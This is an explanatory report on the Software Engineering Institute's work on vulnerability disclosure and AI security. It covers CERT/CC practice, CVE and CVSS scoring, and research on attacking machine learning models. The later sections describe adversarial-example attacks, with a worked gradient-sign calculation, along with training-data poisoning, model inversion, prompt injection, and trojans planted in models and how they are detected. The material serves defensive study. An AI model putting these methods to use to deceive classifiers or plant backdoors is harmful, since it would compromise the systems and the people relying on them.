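# The Software Engineering Institute's work on AI security incidents, AI vulnerability disclosure and AI assurance for the US Department of Defense

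## The institute, the CERT Coordination Center and how vulnerability disclosure works

The Software Engineering Institute (SEI) is a research center at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh that works mainly for the US Department of Defense on software, cybersecurity and artificial intelligence. Since 2023, its AI Security Incident Response Team (AISIRT) has taken reports of security problems in AI systems and helped the companies concerned to fix them. The institute also studies, for military sponsors, how an adversary can fool a machine learning model or steal from it, and how the people who must use a model can tell when to rely on it. Its handling of AI security reports grew out of a practice that the SEI's CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) began developing for ordinary software in 1988.

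### A research center for the Defense Department

The SEI is a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), which means that an outside organization, often a university or non-profit, runs it under a long-term contract with a government sponsor. Federal procurement rules give such centers access to government data and facilities that ordinary contractors could not see. In exchange, a center must stay independent and free of conflicts of interest, and it may not use its access to compete with private companies. The SEI can therefore work with companies, publish methods that they adopt and handle reports about their products.

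How closely the institute should work with industry is unsettled. In its 2026 advertisement for a new director, Carnegie Mellon University asked for someone who would engage with industry "selectively" and protect the institute's neutrality. The university also wanted partnerships in which companies "invest real dollars". These aims are compatible in principle, but they are harder to reconcile for a body that decides when to publish the flaws in companies' products.

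In 2020, Carnegie Mellon University described the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering as the SEI's sponsor within the department. The current five-year contract took effect on July 1, 2025, and the university puts its ceiling at $1.5 billion. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *U.S. Military continues focus on software engineering for artificial intelligence (AI)* gives the same figure from the Air Force office that awarded the contract without competition. HigherGov (2025), a commercial database of procurement records, lists $3.2 billion, but the figure from the two contracting parties is safer to use. Either ceiling could be well above what the SEI actually receives, since it took in nearly $3 billion over the more than two decades that its outgoing director, Paul Nielsen, led it, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Paul Nielsen to Conclude Over Two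 Decades of Guiding the SEI's Growth*.

About 553 people work at the institute, which has three divisions: an AI division formed in 2021, a software engineering division, and the CERT Division, which includes the CERT/CC. Nielsen, a retired Air Force major general, led the institute for more than twenty years. The university named Jason M. Brown as the next director and chief executive on November 2, 2026 (Software Engineering Institute, *Carnegie Mellon University Names Jason Brown Next Director and CEO*, 2026).

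### The Morris worm and the CERT/CC

The SEI opened in early 1985 to improve how the military's software was written, and it began working on security because of a computer worm. On November 2, 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself from machine to machine across the early internet. It got in through flaws in common Unix network programs and by guessing weak passwords, and it infected the same machines repeatedly until they slowed to a halt. A common estimate is that it infected 6,000 machines, about a tenth of those then online. Programmers at several universities analyzed the worm and wrote fixes within days, but they had no agreed way to reach one another, or to reach administrators who had disconnected from the network that carried the fixes.

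Within weeks the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, had the SEI set up the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) as a standing center for future emergencies. Carnegie Mellon University's *Renewed Mission* dates the institute's leading role in incident response from this episode, and the Software Engineering Institute (2023) calls the CERT/CC the world's first computer security incident response team. Its charter directed it to help experts communicate during an attack and to serve as a central point for finding and correcting vulnerabilities. The second task became the larger one. An incident is an attack or failure that has happened, while a vulnerability is the weakness that lets one happen and can often be fixed beforehand.

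### From discovery to publication

*The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (Householder, Wassermann and colleagues, 2017) defines vulnerabilities as conditions or behaviors that allow someone to violate an explicit or implicit security policy. Because the policy can be implicit, a flaw in a payroll program that lets strangers read a company's payroll is a vulnerability even if no one wrote a rule against it. A program that merely gives wrong answers, however, may be defective without being vulnerable.

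Announcing such a weakness before a remedy exists alerts attackers while users can do little about it, but keeping it secret leaves users exposed to anyone else who finds it and takes pressure off the company that should repair it. Most of the software industry has settled on a compromise called coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), in which the people who know about the weakness share the information privately, prepare a remedy and then publish. According to Householder and colleagues, every participant keeps asking what to do with the information and who else needs it, and the process ends when the answers are "nothing" and "no one".

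The person who discovers a vulnerability is called the finder. The reporter, usually the same person, tells the vendor, which makes or maintains the product. The deployer runs the product and must install the fix. A coordinator such as the CERT/CC acts as an intermediary between them. Many cases need no coordinator, but reporters tend to want one when they lack experience or time, when their relationship with the vendor has broken down, or when the flaw affects many vendors or important infrastructure.

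A CERT/CC case starts when someone submits a report through a form on its website. Analysts check whether the report is correct and decide whether to take the case. They turn down some valid reports because the flaw is minor or the staff are busy. If they accept the case, they contact the vendor and, unless the reporter objects, pass on the reporter's name. The vendor then logs in to the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), a web platform where it can review the report and judge its accuracy.

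The vendor then develops and tests a fix, ideally a patch, with the CERT/CC's help if needed. The two try to pass it privately to "downstream" vendors, who have built the faulty component into their own products. How long this takes depends on the product. An app store can deliver a fix to most phones quickly, but Householder and colleagues point out that a doctor's desktop computer may be patched long before the MRI machine whose data the doctor is reading. One or two weeks before publication, the CERT/CC sends the vendor and the reporter a draft of its public advisory, which it calls a vulnerability note. All three may publish on the agreed day, and deployers are then responsible for installing the fix.

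The participants observe an embargo until that day. The CERT/CC's standard embargo has been 45 days since October 9, 2000 (CERT/CC, 2000). CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* counts the days from the initial report, but its guidance to reporters counts them from the first attempt to contact the vendor. The difference should be small, because the staff forward reports as soon as practical. The CERT/CC shortens the period if there is evidence that attackers are already exploiting the flaw, and lengthens it if the fix requires changing a technical standard or the core of an operating system.

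If a vendor does not answer, the disclosure deadline still applies. The CERT/CC sends the vendor a reminder, tries to warn downstream vendors, and publishes with or without a patch. It cannot order a vendor to fix a flaw, so the deadline is most of its leverage. The resulting advice can be blunt. In 2004, it caused some controversy by telling the public to consider a different browser because of a flaw in the most popular one at the time.

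The CERT/CC bases its case for a 45-day embargo on experience rather than measurement. It tells those who want faster publication that a large organization already finds 45 days hard to meet, and that a shorter limit would not make the patch arrive sooner. It tells those who would wait for a fix however long it takes that frustrated researchers would then publish on their own to force the vendor to act. These arguments support having a limit that everybody knows in advance, but they do not show that 45 days is better than, say, 60. The embargo is voluntary. A reporter who submits a case accepts that the CERT/CC has the final say over what appears on its own site, but still owns the information and may publish it elsewhere at any time.

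All of this gets harder as the number of vendors rises. In *Designing Vultron*, Householder (2022) observes that modern programs share so many components that cases with several vendors have become routine, and treats the single-vendor case as the simplest kind. The report, which the Department of Homeland Security funded, proposes a protocol that would let the participants' software keep track of a case. Part of the protocol tracks six yes-or-no facts: whether the vendor knows about the flaw, whether a fix is ready, whether deployers have installed it, whether the public knows, whether a working exploit is public and whether anyone has seen attacks. Only 32 of the 64 combinations can occur, because a vendor cannot have a fix ready for a flaw it does not know about, and nobody can install a fix that is not ready. Once the answer to any of the last three is yes, an embargo serves little purpose.

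### A flaw in several products at once

CERT/CC's vulnerability note *Multiple vendors vulnerable to Unicode Normalization Collision on macOS (APFS)* (November 16, 2026) is a recent example of disclosure and concerns file names on Apple computers. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, often allows two spellings of the same visible text. For example, "é" can be one character, or an "e" followed by a separate accent. Apple's file system, APFS, treats such spellings as the same name, and can do the same with "ß" and "ss". Many programs compare names byte by byte, so they treat the two spellings as different names. If a user forbids a program to access a certain file, an attacker can supply the other spelling of its name. The program finds no match with the forbidden name and proceeds, and the file system opens the forbidden file.

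The same mistake turned up in unrelated programs, with different results:

| Program | Identifier | What can go wrong on a Mac |
|---|---|---|
| libarchive, which packs and unpacks archives | CVE-2026-45110 | A file in a malicious archive overwrites a protected file |
| Deno, which runs JavaScript programs | CVE-2026-49401 | A program reaches files that the user has told Deno to deny it |
| HashiCorp's go-slug, which bundles files for upload | CVE-2026-14978 | Sensitive files slip past the exclusion list into the upload |
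| setuptools, which builds Python packages | CVE-2026-59890 | Excluded files end up in a package (fixed in version 83.0.0) |

Security researcher Tomas Illuminati reported the problem. The CERT/CC notified Apple on May 20, the Apache Software Foundation on May 27, the developers of the Dart programming language on June 10 and the company behind Deno on June 26. It published 180 days after the first notice, four times the standard embargo. The staggered dates suggest that the list of programs to check grew as the case went on, and that each newly notified organization needed its own time to respond.

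Those involved also disagreed about who was at fault. The CERT/CC lists Apple as not affected, although the mismatch comes partly from how Apple's file system behaves. It tells the developers of the other programs to check file names by the file system's own rules. The Apache Commons project, which maintains a compression library, refused to call this a vulnerability in its code. It said any fault would lie with programmers who use the library carelessly, but it offered to help build a feature so that they would not need to take that care themselves. The CERT/CC published the refusal in the note, as its policy on vendors' statements requires.

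The CERT/CC was also only one of several disclosure channels. The setuptools case involved all of them, but Deno's developers settled their part with the reporter through the advisory system of the code-hosting site GitHub, without the CERT/CC. The note still lists the status of Deno's maker as "unknown" above a link to Deno's own advisory, so a reader who relied only on the status labels would have missed a documented vulnerability.

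### Identifiers, scores and priorities

The numbers in the table are CVE IDs, from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures program. Each consists of a year and a serial number and refers to one vulnerability in a product or protocol, so that vendors, scanning tools and newspapers can all identify it the same way. Organizations authorized to assign the IDs, many of them vendors, are called CVE Numbering Authorities. The CERT/CC prefers vendors with that status to assign IDs to their own flaws. It assigns the ID itself if no affected vendor has the status, if the vendor declines, or if a case with many vendors would otherwise stall over who should do it. The record then goes to the public CVE List, and from there to the US government's National Vulnerability Database.

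An ID does not tell anyone how bad a flaw is. For that most organizations use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which produces a number from 0 to 10. In version 3.1 an analyst answers eight questions about how an attack works and what it damages, and a formula combines the answers. For a flaw whose effects stay within the vulnerable component, the formula is:

- Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)], where C, I and A stand for the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, each 0.56 at worst.
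- Exploitability = 8.22 × the product of four values, for the attacker's required position, the difficulty of the attack, the privileges it needs and whether a user must cooperate.

The score is the sum, rounded up to one decimal place. An easy attack over the internet that needs no privileges or help and does total damage gets 5.9 + 3.9, or 9.8. If the attacker must already have local access to the machine, only one of the eight answers changes, but the second term drops to 2.5 and the score to 8.4, which moves the flaw from "critical" to "high".

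Analysts do not always score vulnerabilities consistently. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023) reports a survey of 196 CVSS users, who disagreed on certain questions even for very common types of vulnerability. In a follow-up with 59 of them, 68% gave different severity ratings to vulnerabilities they had already rated. Most participants knew of the system's problems but still found it useful. Small differences in judgment can affect businesses. Payment-card rules, for example, require merchants to show that none of their systems has a vulnerability scoring 4.0 or higher, so an analyst's rating can determine whether a merchant passes.

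Even a consistent score would measure severity, which is only part of risk. A severe flaw in a machine that nobody can reach may be less urgent than a moderate one that criminals exploit daily. Art Manion, who ran vulnerability analysis at the CERT/CC and had contributed to CVSS, made this complaint in a talk, *Desperately Seeking Severity* (Manion, 2017). He had looked for information that would improve decisions about risk, but found severity "with numbers".

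CERT/CC's alternative to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which uses a decision tree instead of a formula and produces an instruction instead of a number. CERT/CC's *What is SSVC?* lists the possible instructions: "defer" (do nothing at present), "scheduled" (fix it during routine maintenance), "out-of-cycle" (fix it sooner than that) and "immediate" (stop normal operations if necessary).

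Vendors, deployers and coordinators each have their own decision trees because they face different decisions. The deployer tree in *Enumerating Action Priority* is based on whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, how exposed the system is, how useful the flaw would be to an attacker and how much harm people would suffer. Active exploitation always rules out "defer". If there is no evidence of exploitation, the result is "defer" or "scheduled", unless the possible harm to people is very high, which makes it "out-of-cycle". If there is no sign of attacks, an administrator with an affected archive tool on an office Mac could therefore leave the file-name flaw for routine maintenance or later.

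CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, has adopted the approach and built its own tree for public bodies and critical infrastructure. It is less certain that the method yields more consistent decisions than CVSS. Someone still has to judge how much harm is "very high", and the Software Engineering Institute listed further testing of the trees as future work in the method's second version. A clearer benefit is that the reasons for a priority stay visible, so two people who disagree can find the branch where their judgments differ.

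### Attacks on machine learning models

A machine learning model gets its behavior from examples, not from rules that someone wrote out. A training algorithm adjusts the model's numerical parameters, often billions of them, until its outputs fit the examples well enough. An attacker can make the model give a wrong answer by crafting a misleading input, such as an image with changes too slight for a person to notice. Someone who can poison the training data by tampering with the examples can plant a behavior in the finished model. An outsider can sometimes extract private training data, or build a working copy of the model, by querying it repeatedly. In prompt injection, which affects language models, the attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or other text that the model processes, and the model follows them as if its user had typed them.

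## The first attempts to record machine learning flaws as vulnerabilities, 2019 to 2021

Researchers have studied how to attack machine learning since at least 2004, but most of their work appeared in academic papers that few system administrators read. Around 2020, security specialists began to enter such attacks in the records that administrators use. They found that the records were meant for flaws with a product, an owner and a fix, and that a machine learning flaw may have none of these.

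### A copied email filter

Pearce and Landers (2019), in *Proofpoint Functional Extraction*, published code for attacking an email filter made by the security company Proofpoint. The filter used a machine learning model to score incoming messages and wrote the scores into each message's headers, the technical lines that mail programs usually hide. The researchers collected scored messages and trained a "copy-cat" model to reproduce the scores. According to AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, what they learned from the copy let them write malicious emails that got past the live filter.

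The flaw became public as CVE-2019-20634 on March 30, 2020. Proofpoint conceded in its *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) that the flaw affected every version of the filter but disputed how much it mattered. The attack depended on Proofpoint's spam rules staying the same, although the company updated them every five minutes. It also depended on the customer using a single detection engine, when most used a second one that adapted to each recipient. Finally, the customer's mail servers had to bounce messages sent to nonexistent addresses, because the bounce carried the score back to the attacker. Proofpoint advised customers to stop such messages at the filter and, if they wished, to leave the scores out of the headers.

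Both measures withhold the scores an attacker could use to copy the model, without changing the model itself. This made the case easy by later standards, since it involved one company, one product and a setting to change.

The severity score is harder to accept. Proofpoint rated the flaw 3.7 out of 10, or "low", by counting a small loss of confidentiality and no loss of integrity. Yet the attacker wants to make the filter pass mail that it should stop, which looks like a loss of integrity. Counting a "low" loss of integrity as well would raise the CVSS score to 4.8, above the 4.0 threshold in the payment-card rules. According to the National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), government analysts filed the flaw under "Incorrect Comparison", a category of programming error that has little to do with copying a model.

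### A vulnerability in an algorithm

On March 19, 2020, eleven days before that entry appeared, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) published a much broader warning in vulnerability note VU#425163. The note concerned classifiers (models that sort inputs into categories) trained by gradient descent, the usual training method for neural networks. An attacker who can influence the inputs to such a model can make it give the wrong answer, often one the attacker has chosen.

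Gradient descent relies on a loss function, L, which measures how wrong the model's output is. At each step, the training algorithm works out which small change to the model's parameters would raise the loss fastest, and makes the opposite change. An attacker can turn this around by leaving the parameters alone and changing the input so that the loss goes up. The simplest recipe, which researchers at Google published in 2014 as the "fast gradient sign method", takes a single step:

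x' = x + ε · sign(∇L)

Here x is the original input, written as a list of numbers such as pixel brightnesses, and x' is the misleading version. The gradient ∇L shows how the loss changes as each of those numbers changes. The sign function keeps only the direction, up or down, and ε is the small amount the attacker adds to or subtracts from each number.

Suppose a model classifies grayscale images of 100 by 100 pixels by whether they show a stop sign. It multiplies each pixel's brightness, from 0 to 1, by a weight of either +0.05 or −0.05, then adds up the 10,000 results and a constant. If the total is above zero, the model classifies the image as a stop sign. One photograph of a stop sign scores +2, which the standard logistic function converts to 88% confidence.

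The attacker sets ε to 0.01, less than three of the 256 shades of gray in an ordinary image file. A lower score means a higher loss for this photograph, so the formula darkens every pixel with a positive weight and brightens every pixel with a negative one.

- Each pixel lowers the score by 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005.
- All 10,000 pixels together lower it by 10,000 × 0.0005 = 5.
- The new score is 2 − 5 = −3, and the model's confidence that it sees a stop sign falls to 5%.

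Random noise of the same strength would typically move the score by only about 0.05, because its ups and downs would mostly cancel. The attack moves the score a hundred times as far because every change pushes it the same way. Unlike this model, a neural network is not linear, but it often behaves almost linearly over small steps, and an attacker can recompute the gradient and repeat the step. Someone who cannot see the parameters can train a copy of the model, as Pearce and Landers did, and use it to work out the changes.

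The CERT/CC's formal definition is too strong because it allows the change to be smaller than any chosen ε. In the example, an ε below 0.004 cannot bring the score to zero, so the photograph is safe from small enough changes. In practice, an attacker only needs a change that people will overlook or ignore. The model would also be just as easy to mislead if someone had set its weights by hand instead of using gradient descent, which makes it doubtful that the flaw should be attributed to the training algorithm.

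The CERT Coordination Center cited attacks that made speech recognition transcribe a recording as whatever the attacker wanted, and face recognition mistake a person wearing special eyeglass frames for someone else. On a closed course in 2019, stickers on the road made a Tesla on Autopilot change lanes. Preparing an attack took from seconds to weeks of computing time on ordinary hardware.

VU#425163 was an unusual vulnerability note. The CERT/CC notified no vendors, because the problem belonged to no particular product and companies seldom reveal which algorithms they use. An embargo would have been pointless because researchers had discussed the weakness for years. There was no patch, and the CERT/CC instead recommended adversarial training, which means adding misleading inputs to the training data with the correct answers attached. It warned that this makes attacks harder but doesn't rule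 them out, and also recommended surrounding the model with other safeguards. It dismissed defenses that clean up the input or hide the gradient, since they fail against an attacker who expects them. Nobody filled in the severity questions, so the page shows a score of 0, which puts the note at the bottom when vulnerabilities are sorted by score.

### Should such a flaw have a CVE ID?

The CERT/CC gave the note its own serial number, VU#425163, but no CVE ID. In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, Spring, Galyardt, Householder and VanHoudnos (2020) asked what would change if machine learning flaws received CVE IDs. All but Galyardt had helped to write the note.

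Whether a flaw gets a CVE ID matters because much security work starts from these IDs. A scanner identifies the version of a program and looks up the IDs attached to it. When federal rules require US agencies to patch all "known" vulnerabilities, people usually take that to mean the ones in the National Vulnerability Database. The database accepts only entries with a CVE ID, so a flaw without one may never reach an administrator's to-do list, even if it is famous among researchers.

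Spring and colleagues considered two things that might receive a CVE ID: the algorithm, which is the mathematical procedure that turns data into a trained model, and the model object, which is one particular trained model. There was a precedent for algorithms, because MD5, a method for computing digital fingerprints of files, has a CVE ID for a flaw that lets attackers produce two files with the same fingerprint. Apple may have set a precedent for model objects. It fixed CVE-2019-8760, a flaw in its Face ID login, by "improving Face ID machine learning models", but released no details.

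The paper's test case for the algorithm was VU#425163. Its test case for the model object was a hypothetical ID, "CVE-tee", based on a real experiment in which a printed T-shirt hid its wearer from two well-known object detectors, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv2. The ID would cover specific downloadable versions of both detectors, trained on COCO, a public collection of labeled photographs. The paper then took both cases through the six services that FIRST, the international association of incident response teams, groups under vulnerability management.

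**Discovery** would need the least change. Researchers who attack machine learning had published more than 1,900 papers since 2014, and they would now count as finders. Counting the vulnerabilities they have found is harder. The CVE rules give separate IDs to flaws that can be fixed independently, so two algorithms with the same kind of flaw would get two IDs, just as two web browsers would. But all products built with the same algorithm would share its ID, even those that use it in a way no attacker can reach. Model objects are easier to count, because they have versions and can stay in use for years. But in 2020 every trained model was vulnerable to an attacker who knew its defenses, so every model would be released with an open CVE ID. Spring and colleagues did not think this was necessarily bad, since it would warn people to be careful.

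Analysts would need new skills at report intake, and the paper suggested a dedicated response team for open-source machine learning, three years before the SEI created AISIRT. Such a team would still have to set priorities, and CVSS fails at this. CVSS scores are based on the reasonable worst case, but the same algorithm can sort holiday photographs or steer a car. The paper scored VU#425163 by assuming an easy network attack that could crash a car, and the result was 10.0, the maximum, even with no loss of confidentiality. It questioned whether that score was reasonable, blamed CVSS more than the flaw, and suggested that the CERT/CC's decision trees would adapt better. Scoring model objects instead would not help analysts decide where to begin, because there would be far more of them and most would probably score above 9.0, in the critical range.

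In **analysis**, a security team checks whether it has the affected component, looks for the cause and devises countermeasures. Few organizations keep a list of the algorithms inside the products they run, and vendors might refuse to supply one, arguing that it reveals trade secrets. Finding the cause was still a research problem for both kinds of ID. An ID for a model object is clearly more useful for devising countermeasures. An ID for gradient descent could support only general advice, while a team facing CVE-tee could require people on a site to wear uniforms, or switch to infrared cameras and a model trained on infrared images. A shirt with a misleading heat pattern is much harder to make than one with a misleading printed pattern.

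**Coordination** would probably begin with confusion, as the finders wondered why a problem they had known about for years needed a vulnerability ID. The coordinator would not know which vendors to call, because a model object has a publisher but nobody tracks the products that contain the model or the variants that others have made from it. Researchers might also see the ID as a black mark and stop sharing their models. Spring and colleagues were somewhat encouraged by medical devices, where manufacturers and security teams had slowly built a working relationship with help from federal regulation. They also cited OpenAI's release of its language model GPT-2 in stages over six months. That example is weaker because OpenAI was holding back its own product out of concern about misuse, and no vendor was using the time to repair a flaw.

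Machine learning researchers generally publish an attack without warning anybody, whereas most security researchers give the vendor time to respond before disclosing a flaw. Spring and colleagues called a conflict between the two customs almost certain but declined to predict which would prevail. Academics are under pressure to publish quickly, regardless of what is assigned the vulnerability ID.

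In the last service, **response**, an administrator finds the affected systems and protects them. Ordinary scanners probably could not detect a vulnerable algorithm, so staff would have to annotate their inventories by hand. Without those annotations, the IDs would change nothing. Even with them, staff might know exactly which systems were vulnerable but have no fix to apply. They could still restrict access to a system or decide that it was not worth the risk. Advice can again be more specific for a model object, if somebody knows where the model is running.

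### By the letter of the rules

The paper also considers whether the CERT/CC could have given VU#425163 a CVE ID under the rules in force in 2020. Those rules do not define a vulnerability strictly. An issue must count as one if the product's owner says so, should count if it violates the product's security policy, and may count if it does harm. The first test can't be applied to gradient descent, which has no owner. The policy test is more promising, because a company that accepts a certain error rate from a classifier has an implicit policy, and an attacker who can cause errors at will violates it.

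The next question was how many IDs to assign. If programmers can implement a specification safely, each product that fails to do so gets its own ID, but if there is no safe way to use it, one ID covers everything. Computer arithmetic with decimal fractions has well-known pitfalls, but programmers know how to avoid them, so it belongs in the first group. No one knew a safe way to train a classifier by gradient descent, so the note VU#425163 belonged in the second. The rules also required the CERT/CC to consider only the rules themselves, and on that basis Spring and colleagues concluded that the note seemed to deserve an ID.

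Several of the authors and the CERT/CC's own analysts were nevertheless uneasy. They preferred to list the problem in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which catalogs types of mistake rather than individual vulnerabilities. The CWE already had a fitting entry, which GCVE's *CWE-1039* describes as covering products that use machine learning or similar means to recognize things such as images or audio, but do not properly handle inputs that someone has altered to cause a wrong answer.

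The analysts had practical reasons. The algorithm has no owner who could repair it, and many trained models never receive input from an attacker. Many organizations also require their staff to promptly fix every vulnerability with a CVE ID, and staff could not have fixed this one. The paper leaves open whether the rules or the analysts' instincts should change.

Overall, the paper called the changes "simultaneously minor and revolutionary". The CVE rules could stay as they were, and inventories and severity scores were already causing trouble elsewhere, so in those respects the changes were minor. But the program had hardly ever dealt with flaws in algorithms, and these IDs would stay open indefinitely. The paper made no strong recommendation for or against assigning the IDs, though it did favor closer ties between the two professions.

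As one reassurance, Spring and colleagues said they expected model objects to receive no more than several hundred IDs a year, compared with about 20,000 CVE IDs assigned in 2019. But they had also argued that all trained models were vulnerable and that model objects would need several orders of magnitude more IDs than algorithms. The low estimate can hold only if most vulnerable models never receive an ID, and they gave no rule for choosing which models would.

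The paper's case for assigning IDs is also less developed than its account of the obstacles. The main proposed benefit was that an ID might start conversations between researchers and security staff, which a thought experiment cannot test. The paper left out the training data and the software framework used to build a model, although it mentioned both as other possible places for an ID. It also set fairness aside as separate from security. Its examples were classifiers, which have a right answer that an attacker can make them miss. A chatbot's security policy is harder to state as an error rate.

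### Disclosure when there may be no fix

A year later, the Stanford policy scholars James Dempsey and Andrew Grotto argued in *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems* (November 2021) that companies and agencies need not wait for the numbering problem to be solved. They applied the usual test of a security problem, whether it damages the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information. Stealing training data, causing wrong answers and forcing an operator to switch off a model all meet that test. They therefore held that existing disclosure practices already cover AI, whether or not CVE and CVSS can be adapted to it. They thought assigning IDs was more feasible than assigning scores, and pointed out that several machine learning products, including Proofpoint's filter, already had IDs.

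This is a good argument for sending a report about an AI model to the security team, but it does not settle whom that team should contact when the flaw is in a method that nobody owns.

Dempsey and Grotto made a more original point about the embargo. If no one knows how to fix the model, the vendor may be no better prepared when the embargo ends than when it began. Organizations would then have to focus on limiting the damage, and would more often have to withdraw a model or decide not to deploy it. They also asked whether users should assume that every model is vulnerable, even without a report. They were reluctant to rule out machine learning in safety-critical settings, but wanted risk assessments to start from that assumption. An embargo can still be useful for an AI flaw if there is something to do in the meantime, such as changing the email settings in the Proofpoint case.

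They advised the US government to say explicitly that its existing rules include AI. CISA, for example, had ordered federal agencies to publish policies for receiving vulnerability reports, and its definition of a vulnerability was broad enough to cover flaws in a machine learning model. But the order did not mention AI, and officials might assume that other rules covered it. Dempsey (2021), in *Managing the Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities of Artificial Intelligence*, wanted people to treat AI as ordinary software, but thought that for the time being they would overlook it unless the rules singled it out.

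Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and a Stanford program that Grotto directed put the question to a wider group at a workshop in July 2022. Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, reported the result. Participants came from industry, academia, law and government, and agreed that AI vulnerabilities differ from ordinary ones in several ways:

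- They arise from the interaction of training data and algorithm, so developers may be unable to predict them before training is finished.
- A "patch" may mean retraining the model, which can be expensive and make it worse at its normal work.
- A flaw may disappear when the owner updates the model, or exist only in one customer's customized version.
- It is often unclear what counts as an attack. Someone who wears sunglasses to avoid face recognition is deliberately misleading a model, but few people would call that hacking.

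Even so, the participants saw no need for a separate system. They recommended that researchers and companies experiment with extending CVE IDs, CVSS scores and coordinated disclosure to AI. They also warned employers against handing the work to existing security teams without more training and resources. Their view supports Dempsey and Grotto's position but is not independent confirmation, since Dempsey and Spring helped organize the workshop and write the report. By the time the report appeared, Spring had left the SEI for CISA.

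In a separate analysis, *Securing AI*, CSET proposed broadening disclosures to inform users as well as vendors, because users have to make more of the security decisions if vendors cannot fully repair their models. CSET also wanted people who find flaws to supply working demonstrations, since a flaw in a base model may be absent from a customized copy and a user may have no other way to check. It considered this less dangerous than publishing an exploit for ordinary software because attacks on models tended to be unreliable outside the laboratory.

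Most of what was known about attacks on machine learning models came from laboratories. Musser and colleagues reported that companies rarely told anyone else when they observed an attack on their models. Several participants from industry and government said that they would welcome regular exchanges of information, but they had no trusted forum for them.

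## Research on attacking and defending models for defense sponsors, 2019 to 2025

With Defense Department funding, researchers in the SEI's AI Division attack models, test defenses and publish much of what they find. Their results help explain why the institute's vulnerability analysts had so few fixes to offer for machine learning flaws.

### Learning, doing or revealing the wrong thing

SEI researchers sort attacks by whether they make a system learn the wrong thing, do the wrong thing or reveal the wrong thing. John Beieler, a US intelligence official, set out this scheme in 2020, and SEI adopted it in a 2021 white paper. A 2023 SEI teaching script explains the scheme with civilian examples such as road signs, but it is easy to apply to military systems.

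Suppose an army trains a model to spot vehicles in drone footage. An adversary could add pictures of tanks with a small painted mark to a public image collection and label them as trucks. If the army trains on that collection, its model learns to report any tank with the mark as a truck. An adversary that cannot reach the training data could paint its tanks in a pattern that makes the trained model overlook them. It could also capture a drone and query the model on board until it could work out from the answers what the secret vehicles in the training pictures look like.

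The SEI's scheme is coarse. It puts both a jailbroken chatbot and an altered stop sign under "do", whereas *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a catalog of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, gives the misuse of generative models its own category. The advantage of the SEI's scheme is that each heading concerns a different part of the work: where the data came from, how the model behaves under attack, and who may query it.

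### Defenses that work against each other

Most defenses address only one of the three, and protecting a model against one kind of attack can expose it to another. The SEI's "Train, but Verify" project, which began around 2020, looked for ways to train models that meet two security requirements at once and to test those models against a realistic attacker.

Adversarial training, the remedy that the CERT Coordination Center recommended in 2020, can also help an attacker learn what a model was trained on. It pushes an image classifier to rely less on faint patterns that people cannot see and more on large, visible features. In a model inversion attack, the attacker starts with random noise and keeps adjusting it to raise the model's confidence in a chosen answer. With an ordinary classifier the result often still looks like noise, but with an adversarially trained one it tends to be a recognizable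 picture. This could matter a great deal if the training pictures show a secret aircraft. Inversion can work on ordinary models too. In an experiment described in the SEI's script, people matched a face reconstructed from a face recognition model to the right person more than 80% of the time.

Hardening a model also worsens its everyday performance. CSET's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defense* gives the example of an antivirus program that has to keep up with new malware. The more its developer hardens it against deception, the worse it becomes at recognizing threats it has not seen before. A defense against one type of attack may also not protect against another. A table in a webinar from CSIAC (2022), a Defense Department information center, lists two well-known defenses, MagNet and Defense-GAN, as protection against misleading inputs but not against poisoned training data.

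Defending models remained an unsolved problem after "Train, but Verify." In a 2023 script, the SEI described a race in which one group proposes a defense and another soon breaks it, with few solutions that work in general. It asked evaluators to state what the attacker wants, knows and can do, to adapt the attack to the defense being tested, and to make the results reproducible.

Experiments on attacks are hard to reproduce because a small change in the data or the training settings can change how well an attack works. The SEI wrote an open-source program called Juneberry to make them easier to repeat. Researchers describe the data, the model and the settings in configuration files, and Juneberry trains the models, tests them and compares the results. Another laboratory can then rerun the experiment from the same files. Andrew Mellinger and Nick Winski presented the software in *Juneberry,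 a machine learning experiment framework tutorial* (2022) at a naval machine learning conference. Juneberry cannot assess whether the simulated attacker in an experiment was realistic.

### Trojans

The tank with the painted mark is an example of a trojan, also called a backdoor, which is a hidden behavior planted in a model and set off by a particular trigger. *The TrojAI Software Framework* (2020) points out that a trojan can survive when someone adapts a published model to a new task. Ordinary testing is unlikely to find the trojan because the model works normally until the trigger appears.

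In 2020 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started the TrojAI program to find trojans in finished models. Outside teams built detectors, and the SEI joined a group of government-funded laboratories that tested them. The program's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters and is fast, but it works less well as models grow. Trigger inversion works backward from the model to reconstruct the trigger. It takes more computing but was arguably more successful.

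Both approaches can wrongly flag a model as tampered with. If most training pictures of cows show grass, a model may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an adversary can exploit that shortcut even though nobody planted it. Detectors often mistook such "natural trojans" for deliberate ones.

SEI researchers also tried to locate trojans inside language models. For each trojan in 40 models, they averaged the model's internal state over inputs that triggered the trojan and over inputs that did not, then subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction along which new inputs can be scored. A common measure of such scoring is the AUC, the chance that a random triggering input scores above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The average AUC across trojans was 0.935 at the best layer of each model, and the signal was usually present by the fourth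 of 32 layers.

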